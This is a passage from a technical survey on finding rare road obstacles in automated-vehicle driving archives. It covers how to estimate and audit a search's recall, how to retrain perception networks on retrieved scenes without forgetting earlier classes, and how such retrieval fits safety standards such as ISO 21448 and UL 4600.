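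*nuReasoning*'s scoring excludes such clips even if Gemini detects the board, because the board did not affect the car's behaviour. This suits Huang and colleagues, who wanted examples of driving decisions, but it is a poor rule for finding perception failures. Waymo's selection is less restrictive here, since neither its rule for debris in the car's path nor its Gemini search for rare objects explicitly requires the car to react.

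The behaviour of other road users can reveal some of these obstacles. If several cars ahead swerve at the same place and the recording car drives straight on, it may have missed something in the lane. A program can search the recorded tracks for this pattern, because the tracker has to recognize only the other cars, not the obstacle.

The clips that *nuReasoning* discards could also help engineers find perception failures. For each clip, the model lists the unusual objects and records whether they influenced the car. If an object was in the lane and the car did not react, perception may have failed, although reviewers would have to rule out cases where the car detected the object and correctly drove on.

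## Estimating what a search has missed

Suppose an investigator searches an archive for "kangaroo", reviews the 500 best matches and finds no kangaroo. The fleet may never have encountered one. A car may have encountered one without recording or uploading the scene, the detector may have missed it, or its track may have been too short to keep. The embedding may also have ranked it 3,000th, or the reviewer may have overlooked it. The result looks the same in every case, so the investigator needs separate evidence of how often each kind of loss occurs.

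### What reaches the archive

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, point out that developers can record and transmit only a fraction of a vehicle's data stream, so software in the car uses triggers to select what to keep. A rule-based trigger reacts to raw signals, such as the jolt of a crash. A semantic trigger reacts to content, such as a detected object or a camera image that matches a given text. An error-based trigger reacts when behaviour differs from what the software predicted. Other triggers compare new data with an existing dataset and keep whatever is rare in it.

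Volkswagen's practice shows how narrow the selection can be. In January 2026 the company announced that it would extend its use of sensor and image data from customers' cars to about 40 European countries, according to MarkLines' *VW Group to expand vehicle data program across Europe*. Volkswagen Group lists the emergency braking assistant, manual full braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres as possible triggers. In an earlier statement carried by Via TT (2024), the company said that it does not transfer data continuously. Tesla's "shadow mode", as *Behavior Forests* (2024) describes it, records data when the driver's behaviour differs from the path the software predicted.

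A driver who sees a kangaroo early and slows down gently would not set off any of the Volkswagen triggers listed here. Engineers could add a trigger for kangaroos, but it would capture only future encounters. It would also have to run on the car's own hardware during the drive, a constraint that *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) emphasizes. Even a triggered recording can be lost. According to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), most event data recorders stop recording when their memory fills up, and the rest overwrite their oldest data, regardless of its value.

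Finding no examples of an obstacle in the archive is therefore weak evidence that the fleet has never met one. Suppose the triggers capture 5% of encounters with kangaroos and the search finds every captured encounter. If the fleet has met 20 kangaroos, the search returns nothing 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Analysis of the archive cannot reveal this loss, because the archive does not contain the missing scenes. Engineers could estimate the loss by having cars upload a small random share of their driving in addition to the triggered scenes.

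### Losses between the recording and the reviewer

Losses inside the archive compound across the stages of the search. Suppose the detector finds 90% of recorded obstacles, the tracker keeps 90%, and the ranking places 80% high enough for someone to review. If the errors are independent, the whole search finds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of the recorded obstacles.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make the same calculation for lawyers who search large document collections for evidence. If keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, ranking software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognize 75% of what remains, the whole process finds only 42%. They criticize vendors who report only the software's recall. It would be the same mistake to report the accuracy of text search on perfectly detected obstacles as the accuracy of a whole archive search.

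Small, distant obstacles break the assumption of independence, because every stage is more likely to lose them. In this invented example, half the obstacles are near and half are distant, and the average for each stage is the same as before:

| Obstacles | Detected | Tracked | Ranked high enough | Found by the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Distant | 81% | 81% | 65% | 43% |
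| All | 90% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

The overall share is slightly higher than 65%, because the stages tend to lose the same obstacles. But an investigator who relied on that average would greatly overestimate the chance of finding a distant obstacle. Engineers can avoid assuming that the stages are independent by measuring each stage only on the obstacles that passed the previous ones. Multiplying the resulting rates gives the exact overall share for the tested obstacles, but that share still doesn't show the difference between near and distant ones.

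### What an empty result rules out

If a search finds each encounter with probability $p$ and the archive holds $k$ of them, the probability that it finds none is

$$P(\text{nothing found}) = (1-p)^k$$

If the data contain three encounters and $p = 0.5$, the search returns nothing 12.5% of the time. With five encounters, this falls to about 3%, so an empty result is fairly good evidence against five or more encounters but weak evidence against one or two. Even a search with 90% recall misses a single encounter one time in ten.

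The formula also assumes that detections are independent, but a detector that misses one flat grey board will probably miss the next one too. An empty result is therefore less informative than the formula suggests. Suppose that half of all object types are easy to detect, with $p = 0.9$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.1$. The average is still 0.5, but if the archive holds three encounters with one object type of unknown difficulty, the chance of finding none is 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% expected under independence. Searching again for "plank" instead of "board" can correct a poor ranking, but it cannot recover an obstacle that was never indexed.

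### Rare matches and false alarms

An investigator can raise recall by lowering the similarity threshold, but then has to review more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million clips in an archive show a kangaroo. A search with 90% recall that wrongly returns 1% of the other clips would return 900 kangaroo clips and about 100,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of the returned clips would be relevant. At ten seconds per clip, the review would take 280 hours. For half of the returned clips to be relevant, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

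Reviewers also miss things. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert who reads an entire document collection achieves about 65% recall, judged against a second expert's independent decisions. People should agree more often on whether a clip shows a kangaroo than on whether a legal document is relevant. But a distant animal is easy to overlook after a hundred false alarms, so it may be worth having two people review the same clips independently.

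### Auditing the clips that the search did not return

Reviewing the returned clips shows how many are correct but not how many relevant clips the search missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two archives for which a search returns identical clips. None of the remaining clips shows a kangaroo in one archive, while all of them do in the other. The labels on the returned clips are the same for both archives, so no calculation based on those labels alone can distinguish the archives.

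An audit therefore has to label a random sample of the clips that the search did not return. In legal document review, this is called an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed items that are relevant.

Often the sample contains no match. If a share $r$ of the unreturned clips is relevant, a random sample of $n$ clips contains no match with probability $(1-r)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $r$ at which this probability is 5%:

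$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 clips without a match, the bound is about 0.1%, or up to about 10,000 missed clips in 10 million. If the sample contained one match, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, or 16,000 clips. *SignalCount* (2026) uses a 10% probability instead of 5%, which gives a tighter bound of 2.3/$n$ with less confidence.

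Calculating a bound on recall requires both a bound on misses and the number of matches found. In the kangaroo example, the search found 900 clips and missed 100, so its true recall is 90%. An audit of 3,000 unreturned clips would most likely contain no kangaroo, but even then it would guarantee a recall of only 900/(900 + 9,900), or about 8%.

To certify a recall of $t$ after finding $G$ matches, the auditor must show that the search missed at most $G(1-t)/t$. *SemReuse* (2026) applies this rule to database searches. For 80% recall, the limit is 225 misses. Ruling out more than 225 would take about 130,000 labelled clips with no matches, but a sample that large would probably include at least one of the 100 missed kangaroos.

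Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the number of labels needed to rule out $m$ or more misses among $N$ unreturned clips grows in proportion to $N/m$, even if the auditor chooses each clip based on earlier labels. For 10 million unreturned clips, ruling out 100 or more misses with 95% confidence requires a random sample of about 295,000 clips with no matches, and ruling out even a single miss requires 9.5 million. Random audits can therefore detect a search that fails badly on common objects, but they cannot realistically prove that an archive contains no examples of a rare one, such as a kangaroo.

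### Errors that make an audit look better than it is

Some auditors choose a sample size by habit. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early legal reviews often used 2,399 documents because that many can estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In an archive of 10 million clips, that margin is 200,000 clips. A random sample of about this size from the whole archive is also too small to estimate recall directly when relevant clips are rare. If one clip in 10,000 is relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains 0.24 relevant clips on average, so most such samples would contain none.

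Stopping as soon as the estimate looks good also biases it. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a large collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half. Reviewers secretly mark a random sample beforehand and stop once they have found half of the marked documents. With ten marked documents, they find only about 45% of the collection on average, because they tend to stop when the marked documents happen to turn up early. Auditors should use a stopping rule that corrects for this, or decide how far to search before looking at the sample.

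Engineers who use the misses found in an audit to improve the search need a fresh sample to test the new version. The old sample would mainly show that they had fixed the errors they already knew about.

The calculations above also assume correct labels. If auditors recognize only 80% of the kangaroos in the clips they review, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Grossman and Cormack warn that auditors who know the earlier decisions tend to repeat them. Mixing returned and unreturned clips without marking which is which would reduce this problem.

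### Sampling where misses are likely

Stratified sampling divides the unreturned clips into groups and samples some groups more heavily. One group could contain clips with scores just below the threshold, tracks too short to qualify, or detections that meta classification discarded. Another could contain clips of swerves for which the software found no cause.

Suppose these suspicious groups hold 100,000 clips and the rest of the archive holds 9.8 million. Auditors label 2,000 suspicious clips and find ten kangaroos, which suggests about 500 misses in those groups. A uniform sample of 3,000 clips would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of including any of the 500. The auditors then label 1,000 clips from the rest and find none. The upper bound on the miss rate there is 0.3%, or about 29,000 clips, so this audit is much better than the uniform sample at finding misses but worse at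 ruling them out.

A finer version gives each clip a chance of selection based on its search score, then corrects for the unequal chances. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes one such method, SUPG, which met recall targets more efficiently than uniform sampling. The gain depends on an informative score. If a detector gives a grey board the same score as empty road, neither the score nor groups based on it will help auditors find the board, so every clip needs some chance of selection.

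### Planted obstacles

Engineers can also measure recall on encounters they already know about. They could drive past objects on a closed test track, add the recordings to the archive and check how many the search returns. This needs far fewer labels, because every planted clip is relevant. By the same formula as before, if the search finds all 29 of 29 planted obstacles, engineers can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 90%. For the same confidence in a recall of at least 95%, the search must find all of 59 planted obstacles, and for 99%, all of 299.

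The staged videos Shoeb and colleagues used for their text search were a test of this kind. Recall stayed below 100% at every similarity threshold because the detector had missed some obstacles, which an audit of the index alone would not have revealed.

The point where engineers insert the test determines which stages it covers. Adding crops to the index tests only the ranking, while adding raw video also tests the detector and tracker. To test the on-board triggers, a car with the fleet's normal software has to drive past the object, and that software has to control whether the scene is uploaded.

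The guarantee covers only obstacles like the planted ones. A search that finds 59 large boxes in daylight may still miss a dark board at night, so the test set should include small, distant and partly hidden objects, with separate results for each type. Real encounters would be more representative, but they need to come from another source, such as test drivers' reports, because the search's recall on encounters it found itself is 100% by definition.

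### Comparing two searches

The overlap between two searches can also indicate how many encounters both have missed. Suppose one search finds 40 encounters, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search then found half of the encounters in the first. If the searches are independent, the second also found about half of all encounters, so the archive holds about 60. Together the searches found 50, so both missed about ten.

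Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, and *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate version to document review. In simulations, its cautious variant achieved similar recall to earlier methods with less reviewing.

For road obstacles, the estimate depends heavily on which searches one compares. A text search and an image search over the same crops both miss whatever the detector missed, so their overlap is misleadingly large and the estimate is too low. Comparing a crop search with a search for sudden swerves should work better, because the swerve search does not depend on the detector. But neither search is likely to find a small object that the detector missed and the driver ignored.

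## Updating perception with the retrieved scenes

Some of the clips a search returns show the wrong thing, and many show the same few obstacles in hundreds of nearly identical frames. People therefore have to review the clips, remove duplicates, label what remains and divide it into training and test scenes. After retraining the network, engineers also have to check that it has not become worse at anything else.

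### Preparing the clips

Reviewers first confirm that a clip shows the object on the road. Rejected clips are worth keeping too, because a shadow or manhole cover that caused a false detection is a useful counterexample in training.

The three dog tracks from the first text-search paper have 488 frames in total but show only three encounters, so a few frames from each, at different distances, are probably enough. The most valuable frames may be those just before a track begins, where the obstacle was already in view but the detector missed it. Annotators can find the obstacle in these frames by following the video backwards from the first detection.

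For semantic segmentation, every pixel needs a label. Engineers can save work by outlining only the new obstacle and keeping the old network's predictions for the rest of the image, but this also keeps the old network's errors. In *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation*, the old network had no class for people and often labelled them as the road behind them. The new network would have learned to label some people as road if trained on these predictions, so the researchers left all known classes in those images out of the training.

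All frames from one drive should go into either the training set or the test set. If engineers instead assign 80% of the frames to training at random, 96% of the test frames have at least one direct neighbour in the training set ($1 - 0.2^2$), and the network can score well by memorizing a particular dog on a particular street. Two cars may record the same mattress on the same morning, so engineers should also group clips by place and time.

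Splitting the data by drive leaves few independent examples. Three encounters with dogs might give two for training and one for testing, and a single success or failure is weak evidence of performance. Staged recordings can enlarge the test set and add obstacles that the search would have missed.

### A new class or a better "unknown obstacle" output

Electric scooters are common in traffic, so they may deserve their own class. A class tells the driving software what an object is and therefore how it might move. Shoeb and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey that avoiding an animal requires a different response from avoiding lost cargo. A separate class is hardly worth the effort for a mattress that turns up once a year, and engineers would do better to strengthen a general output for unknown obstacles.

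*Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) describes a network that indicates which known class each newly discovered class resembles. This could help the software plan a response before anyone has labeled the object.

If nobody has labelled the scenes, software can turn clusters of similar objects into new classes. A car could also look up stored examples while driving, without retraining.

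### Catastrophic forgetting

A network uses many of the same weights for all its classes. If engineers train it only on scooters, the weights change to reduce errors on scooters, and nothing prevents errors on trucks from increasing. This is catastrophic forgetting, which *CLEO* (2024) describes as a tendency to overwrite earlier learning when learning a new task.

Rehearsal counters forgetting by mixing old training images with the new ones. The 2022 study on open-world segmentation used equal numbers of old and new images. It favoured old images containing classes that were rare in the new data or that the network had confused with the new class, such as trucks, trains and cars when the new class was "bus". *Towards Realistic Incremental Scenario in Class Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kwak, 2024) reports that a simple method with a memory of old examples achieved state-of-the-art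 results on several tasks with many new classes. The method also corrects for replayed images that may show the new class under an old label, such as a scooter marked as background.

Knowledge distillation instead penalizes the new network for departing from the old one's answers. If the old network gives class $c$ a probability $f_c$ at a pixel and the new network gives it $g_c$, the penalty is

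$$\ell_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_{c \in \text{old classes}} f_c \ln g_c$$

If the old network assigns a pixel a 90% probability of road and 10% of car, and the new network assigns the same probabilities, the penalty is 0.33. If the new network instead moves 40 percentage points from road to the new class, the penalty rises to 0.85.

If the old network mistook an obstacle for road, this penalty discourages the new network from correcting the mistake. The 2022 study gave distillation and ordinary training equal weight. If the old network labelled a dog pixel as road with 98% probability, the best compromise between the two would be about 50% dog and 49% road, ignoring the extra weights that the researchers gave to rare classes. Switching distillation off for pixels that a person has labelled as the new obstacle would probably work better.

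The third approach is to freeze the old network and train only a new part beside it.

### Classes learned from unlabelled clusters

The 2022 study tested whether a network can learn a class that no person has labelled. The researchers trained networks without a class such as "bus", then retrained them with a cluster of unfamiliar objects as the new class, usually from fewer than 100 images. The table shows the results for three new classes, in percent:

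| New class | IoU of the new class | IoU if people label every class from the start | Known classes: mean IoU before / after | Known classes: mean recall before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Cityscapes) | 39.8 | 72.9 | 68.6 / 68.5 | 80.9 / 77.2 |
| Bus (Cityscapes) | 44.7 | 76.7 | 66.9 / 67.1 | 79.6 / 76.3 |
| Guardrail (A2D2) | 46.1 | 74.6 | 75.8 / 72.1 | 83.5 / 78.4 |

The networks learned the new classes, but much less well than with human labels. Cleaner labels from a network already trained on the class raised the score for people to 59.3 but slightly lowered the score for buses, to 41.4, so label quality was not the only limit.

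Judged by mean IoU on Cityscapes, the networks forgot nothing, but their recall on the known classes fell by more than three points. Precision also rose, probably because the old network had to label every person or bus as some known class and the new one did not. A regression test based only on mean IoU would not show that the updated network overlooks more of the objects it used to find. Engineers should compare recall for each class, and separately for distant pedestrians and other cases where a small loss matters most.

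The researchers themselves warn against changing a safety-related network without supervision, because they cannot rule out large drops in performance.

Fixed cluster labels have another weakness, which is that a person who lands in the cluster for cars stays a "car" throughout training. Uhlemeyer, Lienen and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Class Incremental Learning using Empty Classes*, let the network sort the objects during training instead. They add $k$ output classes that have no meaning yet. One loss keeps the network accurate on replayed images of the $q$ known classes, and another lowers the probabilities of those classes on unknown objects, which pushes the objects into the empty classes. A third loss compares the unknown objects in pairs:

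$$\ell_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{\alpha}{q+k}\, d_{ij} \sum_{c=1}^{q+k} f_c(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of objects $i$ and $j$, $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss. If the network puts a person and a car with a distance of 5 into the same class with certainty, the sum is 1 and the loss is proportional to 5. If it puts them into different classes, the loss is 0. Two similar cars with a distance of 0.1 add very little to the loss if they share a class, but they add nothing if they are separated, so this loss does not directly stop one kind of object from spreading over several classes. Engineers also have to choose $k$ in advance.

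Uhlemeyer, Lienen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes*, an earlier version of the paper, compared this method with the 2022 one. Both networks had to learn people and cars at once:

| Method | People: IoU / precision / recall | Cars: IoU / precision / recall | Known classes: mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | – | 80.9 |
| Clusters as fixed labels (2022) | 40.2 / 68.7 / 49.7 | 81.3 / 86.6 / 93.1 | 65.8 |
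| Empty classes | 33.9 / 37.8 / 76.5 | 84.1 / 87.1 / 96.1 | 65.4 |
| Human labels from the start | 81.9 / 89.2 / 90.9 | 94.9 / 96.8 / 98.0 | 85.4 |

With empty classes, the network found 77% rather than 50% of the pixels that showed people, but 62% of the pixels it labelled as people showed something else. For cars, it was slightly better on every measure. Both methods lowered recall on the known classes by about 15 points, which would make either network unsuitable for use in a vehicle. They could still be useful for suggesting labels for people to correct.

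Rare obstacles would be harder to learn, because an archive may hold only a handful of encounters with a given object, whereas people and cars appear constantly in Cityscapes. For the image classification tests, Uhlemeyer and colleagues also chose new classes that look different from each other. With randomly chosen classes, the method failed on similar ones such as shirts and T-shirts, and it might have the same trouble with flat boxes and boards.

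Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels*, also argues that most methods for adding classes unrealistically assume the new data is fully labelled. But in an archive search, people already review the clips, so labelling a few dozen confirmed obstacles by hand adds little work and avoids most of these errors.

### Adding a class to a frozen network

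In their 2025 paper on adaptive neural networks, Shoeb and colleagues add a small output to an existing network and train it to recognize a class using the crops that a text or image search returns. They keep the original network frozen, partly because certification may restrict changes to a model already in use. The added part has 16 features, compared with 256 in the original decoder.

Freezing preserves the old outputs, but the system may still label a truck as a trailer if the new output gives the truck a high "trailer" score. The training therefore includes a term that pushes the new output to fit examples of the new class better than the old outputs do.

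The unknown-object detector also has to stop flagging an object once the network has learned it. Its score is

$$s = \ln \frac{p_{\text{out}}}{\max(p_{\text{in}},\, p_{\text{class}})}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the pixel's features among example obstacles, $p_{\text{in}}$ their density in ordinary scenes, and $p_{\text{class}}$ their density under the best-fitting class, including any new ones. Suppose a scooter pixel has a $p_{\text{out}}$ of 0.08, a $p_{\text{in}}$ of 0.01 and a $p_{\text{class}}$ of 0.005. Its score is ln 8, or 2.1, and the detector flags it. If a new scooter class gives it a density of 0.2, the score falls to ln 0.4, or −0.9, and the flag disappears without any retraining of the detector.

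This is convenient but risky, because if the scooter class also gives a folded pushchair a high density, the detector will no longer flag the pushchair. Regression tests should therefore include unknown objects that resemble the new class.

Shoeb and colleagues demonstrate the workflow with a Cityscapes model and the 16 kinds of object in the staged SOS and WOS videos. These videos are a much easier source of training examples than a real archive because they show each obstacle in many views.

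### Looking up examples while driving

Retraining takes time, and the updated network needs approval before release. A car that could use stored examples would benefit as soon as engineers added one. *RAC3* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stores past corner cases as images with descriptions. When a new corner case appears, the software retrieves the most similar stored one and gives it to a vision-language model as a worked example. It can then store the new case with the model's answer. The researchers hope that the next time a car meets such a case, it will not need a human to take over.

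*RAC3* scored 74.46 on CODA-LM, a benchmark for understanding corner cases, higher than earlier methods. However, good answers about a picture do not show that a car would drive better. Retrieval also starts only after a scene has been identified as a corner case, so it cannot help with an undetected obstacle. Human correction of stored answers is optional, so an unnoticed error could cause more wrong answers later.

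*Uncertainty-Gated Region-Level Retrieval for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Rajan and Liu, 2025) uses stored examples to correct individual image regions. The memory holds labelled regions from 200 Cityscapes images. For each region where the network's prediction is uncertain, the software finds the five most similar stored regions and blends their labels into the prediction. Rajan and Liu tested this method on 100 other Cityscapes images with artificial motion blur.

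Doing this for every region lowered IoU by 13.1%, because retrieval often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers therefore kept only regions with moderately high uncertainty and, among these, the half with the closest matches. IoU rose by 11.4% on the 117 selected regions, but the average gain over all 939 regions was only about 1.4%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the selection rule using the same regions on which they measured the gain, so it may do worse on new images.

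This experiment used familiar classes in blurred images, and the design would need changes to handle unknown obstacles. The memory stores only regions where the network was confident, which would exclude most retrieved obstacles. Also, a dog that the network confidently labels as road would not trigger a lookup.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, also use the word "retrieval", but their system searches the car's own eight current camera images, not stored scenes. It uses what it finds to adjust the features of lidar points before an existing detector, LIDO, scores them as ordinary or anomalous. The table shows results on STU, a benchmark of unexpected road objects in lidar data:

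| Version | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| LIDO adapted to STU's ordinary scenes | 30.0 | 12.9 |
| With extra layers but no images | 33.0 | 11.6 |
| With a fixed learned memory | 33.5 | 10.7 |
| With the current images (ReinSeg) | 35.7 | 10.6 |

Retrieval from the current images accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points gained in average precision and hardly any of the drop in false positives. When Zhang and colleagues gave the finished system images from another place on the same drive, its average precision fell only to 35.0.

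The study's findings on limiting an update are more useful here. ReinSeg may change each lidar feature by at most 10% of its length. Without that limit, average precision fell to 18.4 and FPR95 rose to 77.8%. In another test, the researchers also retrained the LIDO part instead of freezing it. Segmentation of the known classes improved from 53.4 to 79.3 and average precision from 35.7 to 40.0, but FPR95 rose from 10.6% to 51.8%. An engineer who checked only the first two measures would have missed this almost fivefold increase in false alarms at high recall.

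### Whether the next unknown object benefits

The experiments that add a class measure how well the network recognizes that class. They give no reason to expect better detection of other unknown objects, and the pushchair example shows how detection could get worse.

A general "unknown obstacle" output is more promising. The outlier exposure experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that training a network on some kinds of obstacle also helps it detect others, with slightly worse performance on the known classes.

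Those experiments used inserted objects, not scenes retrieved from a driving archive. Retrieved obstacles may well work better because they have natural shadows, sizes and positions, which inserted ones often lack. Geng and colleagues' comparison of retrieved and generated images supports this only indirectly, because it covered only the classes they had searched for. Ten encounters with each of 50 kinds of obstacle would probably prepare a perception system better for the next unknown object than 500 encounters with dogs.

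Engineers could test this by dividing the retrieved obstacles by kind as well as by drive. They would train one network with retrieved obstacles and another with the same number of pasted ones, excluding animals from both training sets, and then compare both networks with the original on animals. Repeating the test with other kinds of obstacles excluded would show how far the benefit extends.

Better detection also has to lead to better driving. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detecting unknown objects affects later steps such as planning, and described continual learning from retrieved data as still at an early stage. They cited the 2022 study, the work on empty classes and their own adaptive network as first steps. Later work by Rajan and Liu and by Zhang and colleagues does not change that assessment, because neither group trained a network on scenes retrieved from a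 driving archive. None of these studies tests the whole process, from querying an archive through retraining to safer driving.

A practical intermediate measure would be the distance at which the old and new networks first detect an obstacle in recordings not used for training.

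## Retrieval in the safety lifecycle of automated vehicles

When a fleet already on the road shows a weakness in detecting obstacles, the manufacturer has to develop a network that detects them earlier, decide whether the cars may keep driving in the meantime, show that the new software is safe enough to release, and monitor whether the problem returns. These tasks are part of the safety lifecycle, which runs from a vehicle's design through operation and updates to its retirement.

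### From an incident to an update

Suppose an automated car on a motorway hits an aluminium ladder that fell off a van. Engineers first preserve the recording, the software version and the output of each part of the system. They should do the same after a near miss, such as a last-moment swerve around the ladder.

They then look for similar encounters. They can search for the word "ladder", search with a crop from the accident recording, and search manual drives for sudden swerves with no tracked object in the lane. They should also note which recordings and which version of the index they searched, since another detector would have produced a different index.

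Retrieval results allow a rough estimate of how often a fleet encounters an obstacle such as a ladder. If a search of 3 million km of recordings finds six encounters, and recall measured with planted obstacles is 60%, the archive probably holds about ten, or one per 300,000 km. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a week would encounter a ladder about three times a week. Because six is a small count, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 140,000 km to one per 820,000 km, even if the recall figure is exact. If triggers in the cars selected the recordings, engineers have to divide by the distance driven with those triggers active, and the recall has to account for encounters the triggers missed.

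To find the root cause, engineers can run the software from the accident on all six recordings and see at which stage it loses each ladder. This is easier when the stages are separate programs. Shoeb and colleagues kept detection and tracking apart partly because developers of safety-relevant software need to inspect its parts. If the software misses the ladder in the three night recordings but not in the three daytime ones, darkness may be the cause, but the night drives may also have been faster. A simulation or track test that changes only the light could show whether darkness is responsible. The comparison is also biased towards ladders that the detector flagged, although the ones it missed matter most here.

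The cause of a failure may also lie outside perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. More pictures of floods would not fix this defect.

Next, the company has to decide whether to restrict the cars or let them keep driving until an update is ready. A restriction narrows the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may drive, for example by excluding motorways at night. Retrieval can show how often cars encounter an obstacle and give examples of what happened, but people with the authority to stop the fleet have to judge how much risk is acceptable. One ladder per 300,000 km may be tolerable at 30 km/h but intolerable at 120 km/h. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee began reviewing the behaviour behind a recall for freeway construction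 zones in April 2026, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the flooding case, Waymo gave all affected cars an interim remedy.

Retrieved scenes are well suited to testing an update, because replaying them shows whether the new network detects the ladder and from how far away. But if the new software would have changed lanes, the recording cannot show what would have happened next, because the camera stays in the old lane and the other drivers do not react. Testing that requires a simulator or a closed track. The labels also have to follow the same rules as the rest of the test data. In the doctoral thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) found that inconsistent labelling between driving datasets harmed measured performance more than differences in where the images were recorded.

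Nouri, Berger and Törner (2024), drawing on their work with Volvo Cars, note in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* that continuous updating and monitoring is common for smartphone apps. For cars, the manufacturer's safety argument must also be complete and consistent for every release, according to the *SALIENCE4CAV* project page of the Swedish research institute RISE. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore proposes developing the argument together with the system from the start.

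Monitoring resumes after release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the tasks in this phase as collecting data from the vehicles, looking for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, correcting problems and updating the safety documents. In the ladder example, engineers could add a trigger that uploads any scene that appears to contain a ladder, then compare the rate of new encounters with the earlier estimate. If there are fewer reports than expected, ladders may be rarer than estimated, or the trigger may be missing them.

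### What four safety standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed camera or a crashed program. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A perception network that labels a ladder as road may have no malfunction in this sense, because every component works as built.

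The standard's software methods also fit neural networks poorly. Henriksson reports that, at level D, about two thirds of them do not apply to machine learning or would need changes. One method is fault injection, in which testers corrupt a value and check whether the program handles the error. Corrupting one of a network's several million weights reveals little about its robustness, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

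ISO 21448 covers what ISO 26262 leaves out: hazards from a function that is insufficient although nothing has broken, and from foreseeable misuse. It is therefore the most relevant of the four standards for unknown obstacles. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a parked car that the system reliably avoids | a ladder that engineers know the system misses |
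| Unknown | an odd object that nobody considered but the system avoids | an odd object that nobody considered and the system hits |

Developers have to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe groups. Finding a new kind of failure moves the situations that cause it from unknown to known, and a successful update or restriction then makes them safe. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, so a ladder can be a known hazard even if it is out-of-distribution for their network.

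A query for "ladder" helps mostly with known hazards. Browsing groups of image crops or unexplained swerves is a better way to reduce the number of unknown hazards.

Henriksson counts 103 methods in ISO 21448. Of these, 47 are for analysing the system and finding its weaknesses, and 56 are for verifying it and assessing the remaining risk. Henriksson criticises such standards for recommending kinds of safety measures without explaining how to evaluate them for deep learning.

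ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data for training and testing it, the argument that it is safe, and measures during operation. Retrieved obstacles could help with the data requirements by revealing kinds of object that the training set lacks. They could also show whether assumptions about that data still hold once the vehicles are in use.

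UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard also requires companies to monitor indicators that could show a claim in that argument to be false. If a safety case assumes one ladder per million kilometres and a search of recorded driving data finds three times as many, the company has to revise the assumption and everything that depends on it.

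None of the four standards prescribes the search described here, with its detector, tracker and text queries. The manufacturer chooses the method and has to justify it. A company that cites an empty search result as evidence would need to document the search's recall for small, dark and distant objects, since an error in the search tool could otherwise go unnoticed in the safety case.

### Three uses of OoD detection in the lifecycle

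*Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues, 2023) examines how detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution (OoD) detection, could support this work. It starts from a gap between machine-learning developers, who measure accuracy or overlap, and safety engineers, who need evidence that a vehicle meets its safety requirements. The researchers developed their proposal in workshops with several companies and identified three uses for OoD detection.

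A company could use the rate of unfamiliar scenes as a criterion for release, for example by requiring that the software encounter fewer than a set number per hour of test driving. Engineers can also use the rate to choose and extend the operational design domain. If a new city produces many more unfamiliar scenes than the current one, they add those scenes to training and testing before the cars drive there. If a car records a series of unfamiliar images while driving, its software should assess whether to move to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

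Retrieval from an archive fits the second use best, because it supplies the unfamiliar scenes. The thesis also mentions shadow mode, in which the detector runs during road tests and picks out images far from the training data as new test cases.

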